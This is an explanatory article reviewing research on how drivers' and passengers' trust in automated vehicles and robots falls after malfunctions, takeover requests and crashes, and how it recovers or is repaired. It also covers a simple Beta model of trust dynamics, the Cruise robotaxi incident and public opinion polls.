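A failure damages trust in a machine more than trust in a person, according to Proctor (2023) in *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles*, who cites Madhavan and Wiegmann's 2007 review comparing the two kinds of trust. A common explanation is that people expect machines to be almost perfect, so any error shocks them. If that is right, drivers who expect a malfunction should lose less trust when it happens. Kraus and colleagues tested this prediction in a simulated car.

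### A stop on the hard shoulder

In the first of two experiments at Ulm University, 31 people sat in a simulated Level 3 car that overtook slower vehicles by itself while they played Tetris on a tablet. A high score could win them a prize, but a crash or traffic violation would reset the score to zero. After each of seven overtakes, the simulation paused and participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

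For 16 of the participants, the car malfunctioned between the third and fourth ratings. It sounded an alarm, indicated right, slowed down and stopped on the hard shoulder. These participants then drove manually until the automation became available again. The other 15 had an ordinary overtake instead.

The second experiment added a forewarning for about half of its 47 participants. The researchers told them that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop, and let them experience a malfunction and a stop during practice. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

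| Group | Before | Just after | Next rating | Last rating of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | |
| Malfunction (16 people) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| No malfunction (15) | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| Malfunction, no forewarning (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Malfunction, forewarning (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| No malfunction, no forewarning (13) | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
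| No malfunction, forewarning (11) | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |

In the first experiment, trust fell by 0.63 points after the malfunction and had recovered by the next rating. The questionnaire may explain a small part of the fall. Trust also dipped slightly at the same point in two of the groups that had no malfunction, and Kraus and colleagues suspect that asking more questions at that point made people more critical.

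In the second experiment, trust fell by 0.47 points without forewarning and by 0.08 with it. Kraus and colleagues conclude that forewarning can prevent the loss of trust, but they tested each group separately. Finding a significant dip in one group and not in the other doesn't establish that the two groups differed. A rough calculation from their published averages and test results suggests that the forewarned group's dip was about 0.3 points shallower, measured against the average of the ratings before and after it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 points deeper to 0.8 points shallower, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

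It is also unclear which part of the forewarning helped, because the same people received both the explanation and the practice. In the first experiment, everyone had experienced a malfunction during practice without an explanation, and the 16 who had another malfunction still lost trust. Practice alone was apparently not enough, so the explanation may have made the difference.

Average trust at the start of the main drive was not significantly different with the forewarning (5.19) than without it (5.33). This is reassuring for carmakers, who might worry that a forewarning would put people off. It is slightly odd for calibration, because the forewarned drivers learned about a real weakness and met it twice, yet their trust barely moved. They may have concluded that the car stops safely when it can't handle a situation, which is a reason to trust it, or they may have ignored what they had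 learned. We can't tell which, because the experiment had no benchmark for the correct level of trust.

### Takeover requests can cost trust too

A car that issues a takeover request is working as designed, but drivers may still trust it less afterwards. In the first Ulm experiment, an early request lowered average trust from 5.52 to 5.28, but trust returned to 5.52 by the next rating. A later request had a larger effect among people who had seen no malfunction. Their trust fell from 5.72 to 5.12, and it was 5.02 after the automation had resumed driving. This loss was bigger than the one the malfunction caused, although the experiment ended there and trust may have recovered later.

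Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, compared a takeover request directly with a malfunction. At Old Dominion University, 122 students each took seven simulated drives, and the car handled six of them perfectly. On the fourth drive, roadworks blocked the lane about six seconds ahead:

- **No error (38 people).** The car steered around the roadworks.
- **Takeover request (42 people).** The car beeped three times, and the driver had to steer around them.
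- **Silent failure (42 people).** The car carried on towards the roadworks without a warning.

In the silent failure group, 26 drivers crashed, and in the takeover group, one did. Yet trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, either just after the fourth drive or over the rest of the session. In both groups, trust fell after the fourth drive, rose slowly over the last three, and stayed below its earlier peak.

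A car that notices roadworks and asks for help in time is much safer than one that drives into them, so well-calibrated drivers would have lost far more trust after the silent failure than after the request for help. Mishler suggests that drivers may have mistaken the unexplained beeps for a malfunction. Drivers did lose somewhat more trust after the silent failure, and a follow-up test could not establish that the two losses were equal, so a larger experiment might find a difference.

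Mishler also describes two earlier studies, by Gold and colleagues (2015) and Körber and colleagues (2018), in which takeover requests did not reduce trust. Both gave drivers three requests and compared trust before and after the drive, which would miss a temporary dip. Mishler and Chen (2020), in *The Rise, Fall, and Repair of Trust for Automated Driving Systems*, note that such comparisons don't show how trust rises and falls in between. Their own study could show this because it collected ratings after every drive.

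A Korean simulator study, *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), measured trust after every takeover request and found that it rose at first. After practising a takeover, 26 young drivers took over for a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a jaywalker, in that order. Each request came with an icon and a voice message that the automated mode was switching off. Over the first three requests, trust rose by 1.37 points on a seven-point scale among drivers who started with low trust, and by 0.69 among those who started with high trust. It then levelled off in both groups.

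The researchers interpret this convergence as calibration. Some of it may be a statistical effect, because they divided the drivers by their first rating, and people who give an unusually low rating once tend to give a higher one next time. The car also never malfunctioned, so the study can't show whether these drivers would have lowered their trust when they should. It does suggest that takeover requests need not reduce trust if drivers have practised one and the car makes clear what is happening.

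Reaction times did not change significantly as trust rose. But the study had too few drivers to rule out a delay of up to about half a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres.

### Malfunctions in real vehicles

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) had 261 people ride as passengers in a real Level 3 car on a large test track, and nearly half of them experienced a malfunction. Those who did came to trust the car less and to see it as less useful and less easy to use. They also felt more negative about automated vehicles and were less willing to use one. This is stronger evidence that malfunctions lower trust than a simulator can give, because the participants were physically in the car when it malfunctioned. The study measured immediate reactions, so it doesn't show how long the loss of trust lasts.

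Proctor reports that Jaguar Land Rover had 25 people each take nine four-minute trips alone in a real driverless pod, which travels at about 10 km/h. On the fifth trip, the pod drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped abruptly about 15 cm away and then lost power. The wall was a fabric sheet, and the company had programmed the pod to stop there. Passengers' trust fell sharply but recovered straight away on the following trips, and by the seventh trip it was higher than before the incident.

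Another 25 people had the same near miss on their first trip. Their trust fell by about the same amount, but took around seven trips to return to its starting level. By the ninth trip, the two groups reported identical trust.

Proctor suggests that people who had already taken four good trips could dismiss the near miss as a glitch. This is plausible and, if true, gives robotaxi companies good reason to make first rides go smoothly. But these were small pilot trials run one after the other, and people were not randomly assigned to an early or late failure, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

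### Which failures cost the most trust?

People can only lose trust over a failure they notice. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* describes a simulator study in which 38 people each experienced a ransomware attack and a turn signal failure in a Level 3 car. Trust fell more after the ransomware attack.

A car that changes lanes without indicating endangers everyone around it, but the person inside may not realise that anything is wrong. Ransomware is obvious to that person and suggests that a stranger has got into the car's software, so the extra loss of trust it causes may be reasonable. Either way, researchers can't use the size of the fall in trust to measure how dangerous the failure was.

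*Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* asked people to rate their trust in a self-driving car in scenarios with different levels of risk. When the car failed, people trusted it less in the riskier scenarios, but risk made little or no difference to trust when the car performed reliably.

Errors also seem to damage trust more when a person would have found the task easy. Mishler describes a 2006 experiment by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson in which people used an automated aid to search for target letters among other letters. Those who saw the aid fail on easy searches trusted and relied on it less, and became more confident in their own ability, than those who saw it fail on hard ones.

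This reaction makes sense if what is easy for people is also easy for machines. A person who can't add 2 and 2 probably can't do long division. But a camera can lose a white lorry in the glare while tracking 30 other vehicles more accurately than any human could. A driver who sees it miss the lorry will probably underestimate how well it tracks the others.

Mishler hoped to test this in a car by having some students drive in daylight and others at night. The students didn't rate the night drives as more difficult, and lighting made no significant difference to their trust, so the experiment didn't answer the question.

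Most of these studies rely on ratings that people give after the event. Seet and colleagues (2020) studied trust in automated vehicles using EEG recordings of brain activity, because EEG responds faster than gaze or heart rate. Researchers might eventually use such recordings to identify which moment of a malfunction reduces trust.

### Quick and slow recoveries

Kraus and colleagues found that trust recovered by the next rating, while Mishler found that it had not fully recovered three drives later. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

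| Event | What happened next | Recovery of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction at Ulm | The car stopped safely by itself | By the next rating |
| Pod near miss on the fifth trip | The pod stopped just in time | On the following trips |
| Pod near miss on the first trip | The pod stopped just in time | After about seven trips |
| Silent failure at Old Dominion | 26 of 42 drivers crashed | Incomplete after three drives |
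| Takeover request at Old Dominion | 1 of 42 drivers crashed | Incomplete after three drives |

The severity of the outcome doesn't explain why trust was just as slow to recover after a takeover request that almost everyone handled safely. A lack of good experience beforehand doesn't explain the slow recovery either, since the Old Dominion students had already taken three faultless drives with about five potential hazards in each.

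Whether the car or the driver dealt with the problem may matter more. The Ulm car and the pod both stopped themselves, so people saw that the vehicle could cope when something went wrong. At Old Dominion, the driver had six seconds to prevent a crash. The two takeover requests at Ulm only partly fit this explanation, because the driver had to step in both times but trust recovered quickly after the first.

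The wording of the question probably also played a part. Mishler told participants to rate the system as a whole and to take all their drives into account, so a failure on the fourth drive should still have affected their ratings on the seventh. Kraus and colleagues asked for a rating after each overtake, and some people may have answered mainly about the one they had just seen. If so, part of the quick recovery at Ulm reflects a good overtake rather than renewed trust in the car.

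### A formula for gaining and losing trust

Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) proposes a simple model of how trust changes with each success or failure. It describes trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. One of them, α, grows with good experiences, and the other, β, grows with bad ones. The expected level of trust is

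trust = α / (α + β).

Each success adds *w_s* to α, and each failure adds *w_f* to β. These weights can differ from person to person. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) reports that Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people working with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission, and that its predictions were typically off by about 0.07.

Suppose a driver has α = 18 and β = 2, so her trust is 18/20 = 0.90, and each success adds 1 to α. The effect of a single failure depends on how heavily she weighs it:

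| | Failure counts five times as much (*w_f* = 5) | Failure counts the same (*w_f* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after one failure | 18/25 = 0.72 | 18/21 = 0.86 |
| Successes needed to return to 0.90 | 45 (63/70) | 9 (27/30) |

More generally, if trust was *T* before the failure, the number of successes needed to restore it is (*w_f* / *w_s*) × *T* / (1 − *T*), so higher trust takes more successes to rebuild. Even if a failure counts no more than a success, a driver whose trust was 0.99 needs 99 successes to return to that level.

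The model also shows that when trust is already high, a failure changes it more than a success does, even with equal weights, because the driver expected a success. Another success would have raised this driver's trust by only 0.005, from 0.900 to 0.905, while a failure lowers it by 0.043. A steep fall after a failure therefore doesn't prove that people are unfair to machines.

Experiments with robots show similar patterns. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people watched a robot clear a table, and those who trusted it more lost more trust when it failed. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot delivered building materials. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the robot succeeded, then fell below its starting level, to 57.0, after one failure.

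The model fits the pod results less well. A passenger on her first trip has little experience, so her α and β should be small. With α = 1.8 and β = 0.2, her trust is also 0.90, but a failure with a weight of 1 cuts it to 1.8/3 = 0.60. She then needs nine successes to return to 0.90, the same number as the driver with ten times her experience. The model therefore predicts that an early failure reduces trust more than a later one but takes no longer to recover from. Proctor found that trust fell by about the same amount in both cases but recovered much more slowly after the early failure.

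The model can't easily reproduce the quick recovery at Ulm either. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust there was about 0.78 before the malfunction. For a single overtake to restore it, a success would have to count nearly four times as much as the malfunction, and successes with that much weight would have pushed trust much higher during the first three overtakes. People seem to revise their interpretation of a failure as they learn more, whereas the model doesn't revise a failure after adding it to β.

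### When is a loss of trust justified?

Suppose the driver's α and β are simple counts, so she has seen 18 successes and two failures. After a third failure, the car has succeeded 18 times out of 21, so trust of 0.86 is a fair estimate based on what she has seen, and 0.72 is an overreaction.

More experience won't correct this overreaction. If the car goes on succeeding 90% of the time, the trust of a driver who counts each failure five times will settle at around

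(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5) = 0.64.

She will almost certainly keep distrusting the car however long she uses it. Her trust could return to 0.90 if the car succeeded 45 times in a row, but the chance of that is less than 1%.

Giving a failure heavy weight can be justified when it reveals a lasting weakness. Suppose all 18 successes were on clear roads, and the latest failure came when the car first met temporary yellow lines at roadworks. That failure is better evidence of how the car handles yellow lines than all the successes are. The driver's trust in the car should fall sharply at roadworks but hardly change on clear roads.

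*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) similarly argues that when cars talk to their passengers, a wrong explanation, a forgotten preference and a failed manoeuvre affect different expectations. For example, if a robotaxi forgets that a passenger likes a cool cabin, she learns very little about how well it brakes.

The formula also ignores how severe a failure is, so a scraped bumper and a fatal crash can add the same amount to β. Severity matters more for reliance. After the near miss with the wall, a passenger might believe the pod is only slightly more likely to fail than she had thought, but still keep a hand near the emergency stop button.

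By the same reasoning, a car that can drive into roadworks without warning deserved less trust than the students gave it after three faultless drives. Trust that stayed below that level after the silent failure may therefore have been better calibrated, although Mishler describes the incomplete recovery as a drawback. The lasting loss of trust after the takeover request is harder to justify, because the car had detected its limit and warned the driver in time.

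At Ulm, by contrast, trust may have recovered too quickly, since one good overtake is weak evidence that the car won't malfunction again. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* recommends judging recovery partly by people's later choices about the capability that failed. For the forewarned drivers, the test would be whether they look up from their game when a large white lorry appears, and whether they keep playing when the road ahead is clear.

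## Can lost trust be regained?

After a failure, trust can *recover* because the car drives well, or someone can try to *repair* it with words. Kraus et al. observed recovery through error-free driving at Ulm. In the Beta model, trust can be regained only this way, because words add nothing to either count.

Suppose a car follows the old white lines at roadworks and drifts towards the next lane until its driver steers it back. The car could then give one of four kinds of message. *Having the Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) defines these kinds in a review of research on robots, and the last column of the table gives the review's results for each.

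| Message | What the car might say | Results in robot studies |
|---|---|---|
| Apology (expresses regret) | "I'm sorry I drifted out of the lane." | Repaired trust in three studies, had no effect in three, lowered trust in one |
| Explanation (gives the reason) | "I followed the white lines instead of the yellow ones." | Repaired trust in one study, failed in three, mixed in one |
| Promise (commits to doing better) | "I'll follow the yellow lines next time." | Worked in one study only alongside an explanation; in another, improved only how well-meaning the robot seemed |
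| Denial (rejects the blame) | "I was in my lane. The road markings were wrong." | Worked in one study and failed in another; in a third, did not repair trust in the robot's competence and lowered trust in its integrity |

This tally is crude because a small study can easily miss a real effect, but it gives carmakers little reason to expect any of these messages to work reliably. Drivers can learn where the car might drift again only from the explanation.

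### An apology in a real car

Xu and colleagues ended their test-track study of malfunctions by suggesting that trust repair deserved attention, and three of them later tested it. In *To Err is Automation* (Liu, Chu and colleagues, 2024), 257 people experienced a failure of an automated car on a test track. About half then heard a message that combined an apology, an explanation and a promise, in either a human voice or the voice of Apple's assistant Siri.

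Neither version repaired trust. The human voice did reduce some of the other damage, such as the drop in people's willingness to use an automated vehicle, but mainly among people with little driving experience.

This is the best evidence on repairing trust in cars, because the participants were sitting in a real vehicle that had just failed. Comparing two groups of about 128 people would usually reveal a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, so the message probably had little or no effect on trust. But the three parts of the message were given together, so we can't tell whether an explanation alone would have done better. An apology that draws attention to the car's mistake could even cancel out the benefit of a good explanation.

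The car worked the same way after the explanation as it had when it failed, and only what people knew about it had changed. If the explanation gave them no reason to expect fewer failures, they were right not to trust the car more.

Other evidence on vehicles is weaker. *Trust Repair Strategies with Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kohn, Quinn and colleagues, 2018) explored a wide range of messages. Lu, Konishi and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes an Apology More Effective?*, summarise it as finding that some apologies did better than other strategies. Esterwood and Robert describe two experiments by Kohn's group. In one, apologies repaired trust after unsafe behaviour and did so better than denials. In the other, an apology for poor navigation made no detectable difference. In preliminary results from Esterwood et al. (2023), promises from unmanned ground vehicles had only a marginal effect on how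 trustworthy people found them.

Lu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, an online survey of 1,074 Americans about the navigation systems they already used. Participants imagined three errors, and after each one saw an apology as plain text, with an emoji or with a sad cartoon car. They rated their trust from 0 to 100 at the start and after each apology:

- After a pointless detour that cost five minutes, trust was 20 points lower.
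- After bad traffic information that made them late for work, it was 24 points lower.
- After directions that left them stranded in the mountains, it was 31 points lower.

The style of the apology made no significant difference. Everyone saw an apology, so the survey can't show whether apologising helped. It does suggest that a carmaker would gain little by adding a sad face to the message, and that the consequences of an error matter more than how the apology looks.

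### When the same thing happens again

A car that drifts at roadworks today may do so again next week. The evidence on repeated failures comes from research on robots rather than cars. In a study by Esterwood and Robert, 100 people checked the boxes that a robot fetched in a virtual warehouse. The robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten attempts. After each mistake, depending on the participant's group, it apologised, denied the error, explained it, promised to do better or stayed silent.

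How well the messages worked depended on how much people already liked the idea of working with a robot. This attitude mattered most after the second mistake, and more for promises than for the other messages. Esterwood and Robert had predicted that promises and explanations would work best on people who already liked robots, because those messages let them keep their good opinion. Each group had at most 25 people, so the finer differences between messages and between mistakes are uncertain.

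The robot promised, "I'll do better next time and get the right box." It then made the same mistake twice more, as the researchers had programmed it to. If the first promise raised someone's trust, it made that trust less well calibrated.

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment by Esterwood and Robert, in which a robot made repeated mistakes and no strategy brought trust back to its original level. Webb and colleagues suggest the next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover. That may be true, but people shouldn't trust a robot that keeps making mistakes as much as they did before they saw any.

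### An error or a choice

A car might also do something a passenger dislikes because its developers chose that behaviour. For example, a robotaxi might squeeze past a cyclist to avoid a delay. This is an error if the car misjudged the gap, but a design choice if it judged the gap correctly and its developers had accepted the risk.

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of errors with explanations of deliberate choices, using a computer game rather than cars. On two missions, 44 students followed a robot or a human soldier through an area with hidden explosives, and an explosive went off a few metres ahead of them. On one mission, the guide explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it explained that it had chosen the fastest route because they were losing time.

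Participants rated the guide's ability, its benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and its integrity from 1 to 5:

| | Before | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error: weak sensor** | | | |
| Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Choice: fastest route** | | | |
| Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
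| Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Kox and colleagues conclude that explaining an error repaired all three aspects of trust, while explaining a choice repaired only trust in the guide's ability. But trust in ability recovered only partly, staying at least a full point below its starting level in both cases. Every participant received an explanation, so some of the rise may also have come from a minute or two without another explosion. That can't explain why trust in the guide's benevolence returned to its original level when the guide explained an error but fell further when it explained a choice. It made no difference whether the guide was a robot or a human.

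The explanation people liked better may have been worse for calibrating their trust. They rated the guide's ability higher after learning that its sensor was too weak to detect explosives, even though such a guide will probably miss the next one too. Similarly, people in the Warwick experiment trusted the weak car more after hearing how poor it was. The explanation of the guide's choice was more useful. People learned from it that the guide would put speed ahead of their safety, and they lowered their opinion of its benevolence accordingly. Kox and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can lower trust and still make it more accurate.

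Some choices do deserve forgiveness. Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game in which a robot refused to help them straight away because it was rescuing somebody else. Half the players were told "I'm busy." The rest learned that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game:

| | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
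|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Reason given | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The reason didn't prevent the initial drop in trust, but players who heard it had almost fully regained their trust by the end. The first rating alone would have shown little benefit. The recovery was also appropriate, because the robot had behaved well and the players hadn't known it.

The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of explanations, since "I'm busy" is a rude reply and might have done more harm than silence. On a longer trust questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, scores also fell by almost the same amount in both groups (6.4 and 5.8 points out of 100). Only the 6.4-point fall was statistically significant, but the difference between the two was tiny.

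### Repair as persuasion

Apologies restore trust in some experiments and fail in others. In *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, Pak and Rovira (2023) argue that researchers have concentrated on the message and neglected the person hearing it. They treat trust repair as persuasion and borrow the *elaboration likelihood model*, which Petty and Cacioppo published in 1986 to explain similarly inconsistent findings about persuasion.

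In this model, a message can change someone's attitude by two routes:

- **The central route.** The message contains real information about the failure, and the person has the motivation and mental capacity to think it through. Repair by this route should last, and repeating the message should strengthen it.
- **The peripheral route.** The person accepts a simple cue, such as an apology or a friendly voice, without much thought. Repair by this route should be brief, and repetition should weaken it.

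The same words can work by either route. In one of Pak and Rovira's examples, a self-driving car swerves to avoid a pothole and apologises without giving a reason. A passenger who saw the pothole can supply the reason and take the central route, while one who was looking at a phone can only accept or reject the apology.

Judging by the model, timing matters more in some modes than in others. A Level 3 driver who has just taken over at roadworks is busy steering and unlikely to give an explanation much thought, so the car would do better to wait until the driver has less to do. A robotaxi passenger has nothing else to do and could take in the explanation immediately, unless the failure was frightening.

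Pak and Rovira argue that differences in workload, motivation and the timing of the trust rating could explain many of the conflicting results. This is plausible, but the studies they reinterpret did not report people's motivation or abilities, so Pak and Rovira had to infer which route people had taken. If researchers can assign the route after seeing the results, the model can fit almost any result. To test it, researchers would need to vary both the information in the message and how busy people are, then measure trust again weeks later. It would count against the model if, among people with time to think, the effect of an explanation lasted no longer than that of a bare apology.

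The firefighting game fits the model fairly well, because the more informative message led to better recovery over several minutes. The navigation survey fits less well, because emotional cues should appeal to people on the peripheral route, yet the emoji and the cartoon car did no better than plain text.

The central route doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Someone can think carefully about a detailed but false explanation, and according to the model, the resulting trust will be hard to change.

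### What Cruise left out

A company's account of a serious crash reaches many people who were not in the car. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi and drove away. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but hit her too, and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then began to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 11 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

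The next day, Cruise told reporters about the driver who had fled and said that its own car had braked hard, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise staff also met officials from the California DMV and played them a video. The DMV later said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise had tried to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, rather than a deliberate plan to deceive them.

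The consequences came over the next 14 months:

- **October 2023:** The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the US.
- **November 2023:** Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned.
- **December 2023:** Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.
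- **2024:** Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's public utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA over its reporting of the crash. It also agreed to a $500,000 fine to resolve a federal criminal case about a false report.
- **December 2024:** General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost and growing competition.

The penalties in 2024 were for what Cruise had failed to report, and the recall was for how the car drove. It is harder to tell how much of the suspension was due to the crash and how much to Cruise's incomplete account of it. At first the DMV believed that the car had hit a woman thrown into its path and then stopped, and it left the permits in place. The DMV says it then learned from another government agency that the car had dragged her, so it discovered the dragging and Cruise's failure to tell officials about it at the same time. Cruise gave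 the DMV the full video on 13 October, and the DMV suspended the permits on 24 October, citing both safety and misrepresentation.

The dragging might have led to a suspension even if Cruise had described it on the first day. Cruise was already under pressure because the DMV had made it halve its San Francisco fleet that August after a collision with a fire engine. But the omission did further damage, because a regulator relies on a company's reports for much of what it knows about the cars, and one incomplete report is a reason to doubt the others. A software update that fixes how a car behaves after a collision can't restore confidence in the company's reports.

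Research on robots makes a similar distinction between failures of competence and failures of integrity. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment by Quinn in which apologies repaired trust after failures of competence but damaged it after failures of integrity. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming outside factors was the most effective explanation for a robot's failure and admitting a lack of integrity was the least effective. In its first account, Cruise pointed to an outside factor, the other driver. That driver had caused the first collision, so the account was true, but it was also misleading.

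The public's reaction is even harder to attribute. AAA, an American motoring organisation, surveys US drivers every year. In early 2023, months before the Cruise crash, 68% were afraid of fully self-driving vehicles, 13 points more than a year earlier, according to Self Drive News' *AAA survey shows increasing apprehension toward fully self driving vehicles*. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that the figure fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. A national question about self-driving vehicles in general is too broad to detect a loss of trust in one company in San Francisco, but the surveys give no sign that the case turned the country against the technology.

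### What the public thinks

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) covers a longer period. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each summer, showed them a video explaining the levels of automation, and asked how much they would trust each level to avoid a crash. Trust in Level 2 rose over the seven years, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. People also became less comfortable with the idea of a Level 5 taxi, bus or private car, but more comfortable with a Level 5 train.

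A group of 316 drivers answered both early and late in the period. The foundation warns that they don't necessarily represent the country, but their answers show who changed their minds. Of those who at first preferred Level 5, 57% later chose a lower level. Because Level 5 is the highest level, they could only move down, so the overall shares are more informative. Combining the published percentages shows that the share of these drivers who preferred Level 4 or 5 fell from about 34% to 25%, while the share who preferred Level 2 rose from 24% to 32%.

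The foundation suggests that these views were shaped by news coverage, including reports of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through active police scenes, but the survey did not test this.

More recent polls give different results depending on the question. Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (October 2026) reported that people in the US may be warming to self-driving cars, although many are not ready to give up control of the car. The same month, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reported that Americans' impression of Waymo, the robotaxi company, had declined during 2026, while more of them would consider using it. Someone can think less of the company after reading about an accident and still want a ride now that the service has reached their city.

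Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November 2026, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. They feared job losses most, according to Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners felt uncomfortable about the cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

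### Why polls don't measure calibration

Calibration compares trust with what a particular car can do, but these polls measure only trust, and most aren't about a particular car. The AAA Foundation's Level 5 car, which drives anywhere at any time, doesn't exist, so no one can check whether people trust it too much. The Foundation also kept the same definitions from 2019 to 2025, while the real cars changed. Falling trust would mean growing distrust, in the sense of trusting cars less than their abilities justify, if robotaxis became safer over those years, but it could mean better calibration if people had expected too much in 2019.

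The rise in trust in Level 2 is just as ambiguous, because the survey question doesn't distinguish trust in the car alone from trust in the car with a human supervising. A Level 2 car relies on that person to help it avoid crashes, so trusting the two together may be justified, but trusting the car to manage without supervision is not.

Most respondents also have little experience with driverless cars. Only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had recently used a driverless ride service, even though such rides are available there, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Robotaxi riders can describe how their trust changes during a ride, but poll respondents who have never taken one mostly report what they have heard.

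People can be uneasy about self-driving cars without distrusting them. A taxi driver, for example, may be very uneasy about a robotaxi because she believes it is safer than she is. AAA Western and Central New York's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13% of drivers considered developing self-driving vehicles a priority in 2025, down from 18% in 2022. Yet the share who would trust one enough to ride in it rose from 9% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, according to My Central Oregon's *AAA*. These questions measure different things, and neither shows whether people's trust is accurate.

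Pollsters could measure calibrated trust better by asking about facts. They might ask how often a named robotaxi service has injury crashes compared with human drivers on the same streets, then check the answers against the record. They could also ask where the cars can and can't drive. People who answered accurately might still dislike the cars, but pollsters would know that ignorance of these facts wasn't the reason.

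### When trust should stay low

In most trust repair experiments, success means returning trust to its original level. That is the right goal if the car was not at fault, or if engineers have fixed the problem. If the car will make the same mistake again, restoring trust makes calibration worse.

The driver of the car that followed the wrong lines at roadworks has since received a software update, but she doesn't know whether it fixed the fault. If a fixed car handles 99% of roadworks and an unfixed one 70% (both figures are invented), and she thinks the fault is as likely to be fixed as not, her trust in the car at roadworks should be halfway between, at 84.5%.

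| What happens next | Chance that the car is fixed | Trust at roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| The car promises to do better, as it would whether fixed or not | 50% | 84.5% |
| It handles five sets of roadworks without error | 85% | 95% |
| It fails at the next roadworks | 3% | 71% |

The promise should not change her trust, because she would hear it whether or not the car had been fixed. If it persuades her that the car is fixed, her trust rises to 99%, which is 29 points too high if the fault is still there. Five runs without a failure would be evidence of a fix, since an unfixed car has an 83% chance of failing at least once in five runs. But making those runs herself would put her at some risk, so engineers should do them first and tell her the result.

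A promise is more credible when something backs it up, such as a recall that regulators have checked or a published test of the new software. Cruise's recall did at least change the cars. It justified renewed trust only if the new software worked and people could believe the company's account of it.

Fully restoring trust may also be the wrong goal. Webb and colleagues discuss trust that is "good enough" for people to keep working with a robot, and note that aiming for this may avoid overtrust. For this driver, that could mean using the automation on clear motorways but taking the wheel at roadworks until there is evidence that the problem has been fixed.

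Pak and Rovira list *trust dampening*, alongside repair, among the ways an automated system can manage a long relationship with its user. If the car hasn't been fixed by the next roadworks, it might tell the driver, "I can't follow yellow lines reliably. Please steer here." The driver's trust in the car at roadworks would probably fall, which is appropriate because the car is unreliable there.
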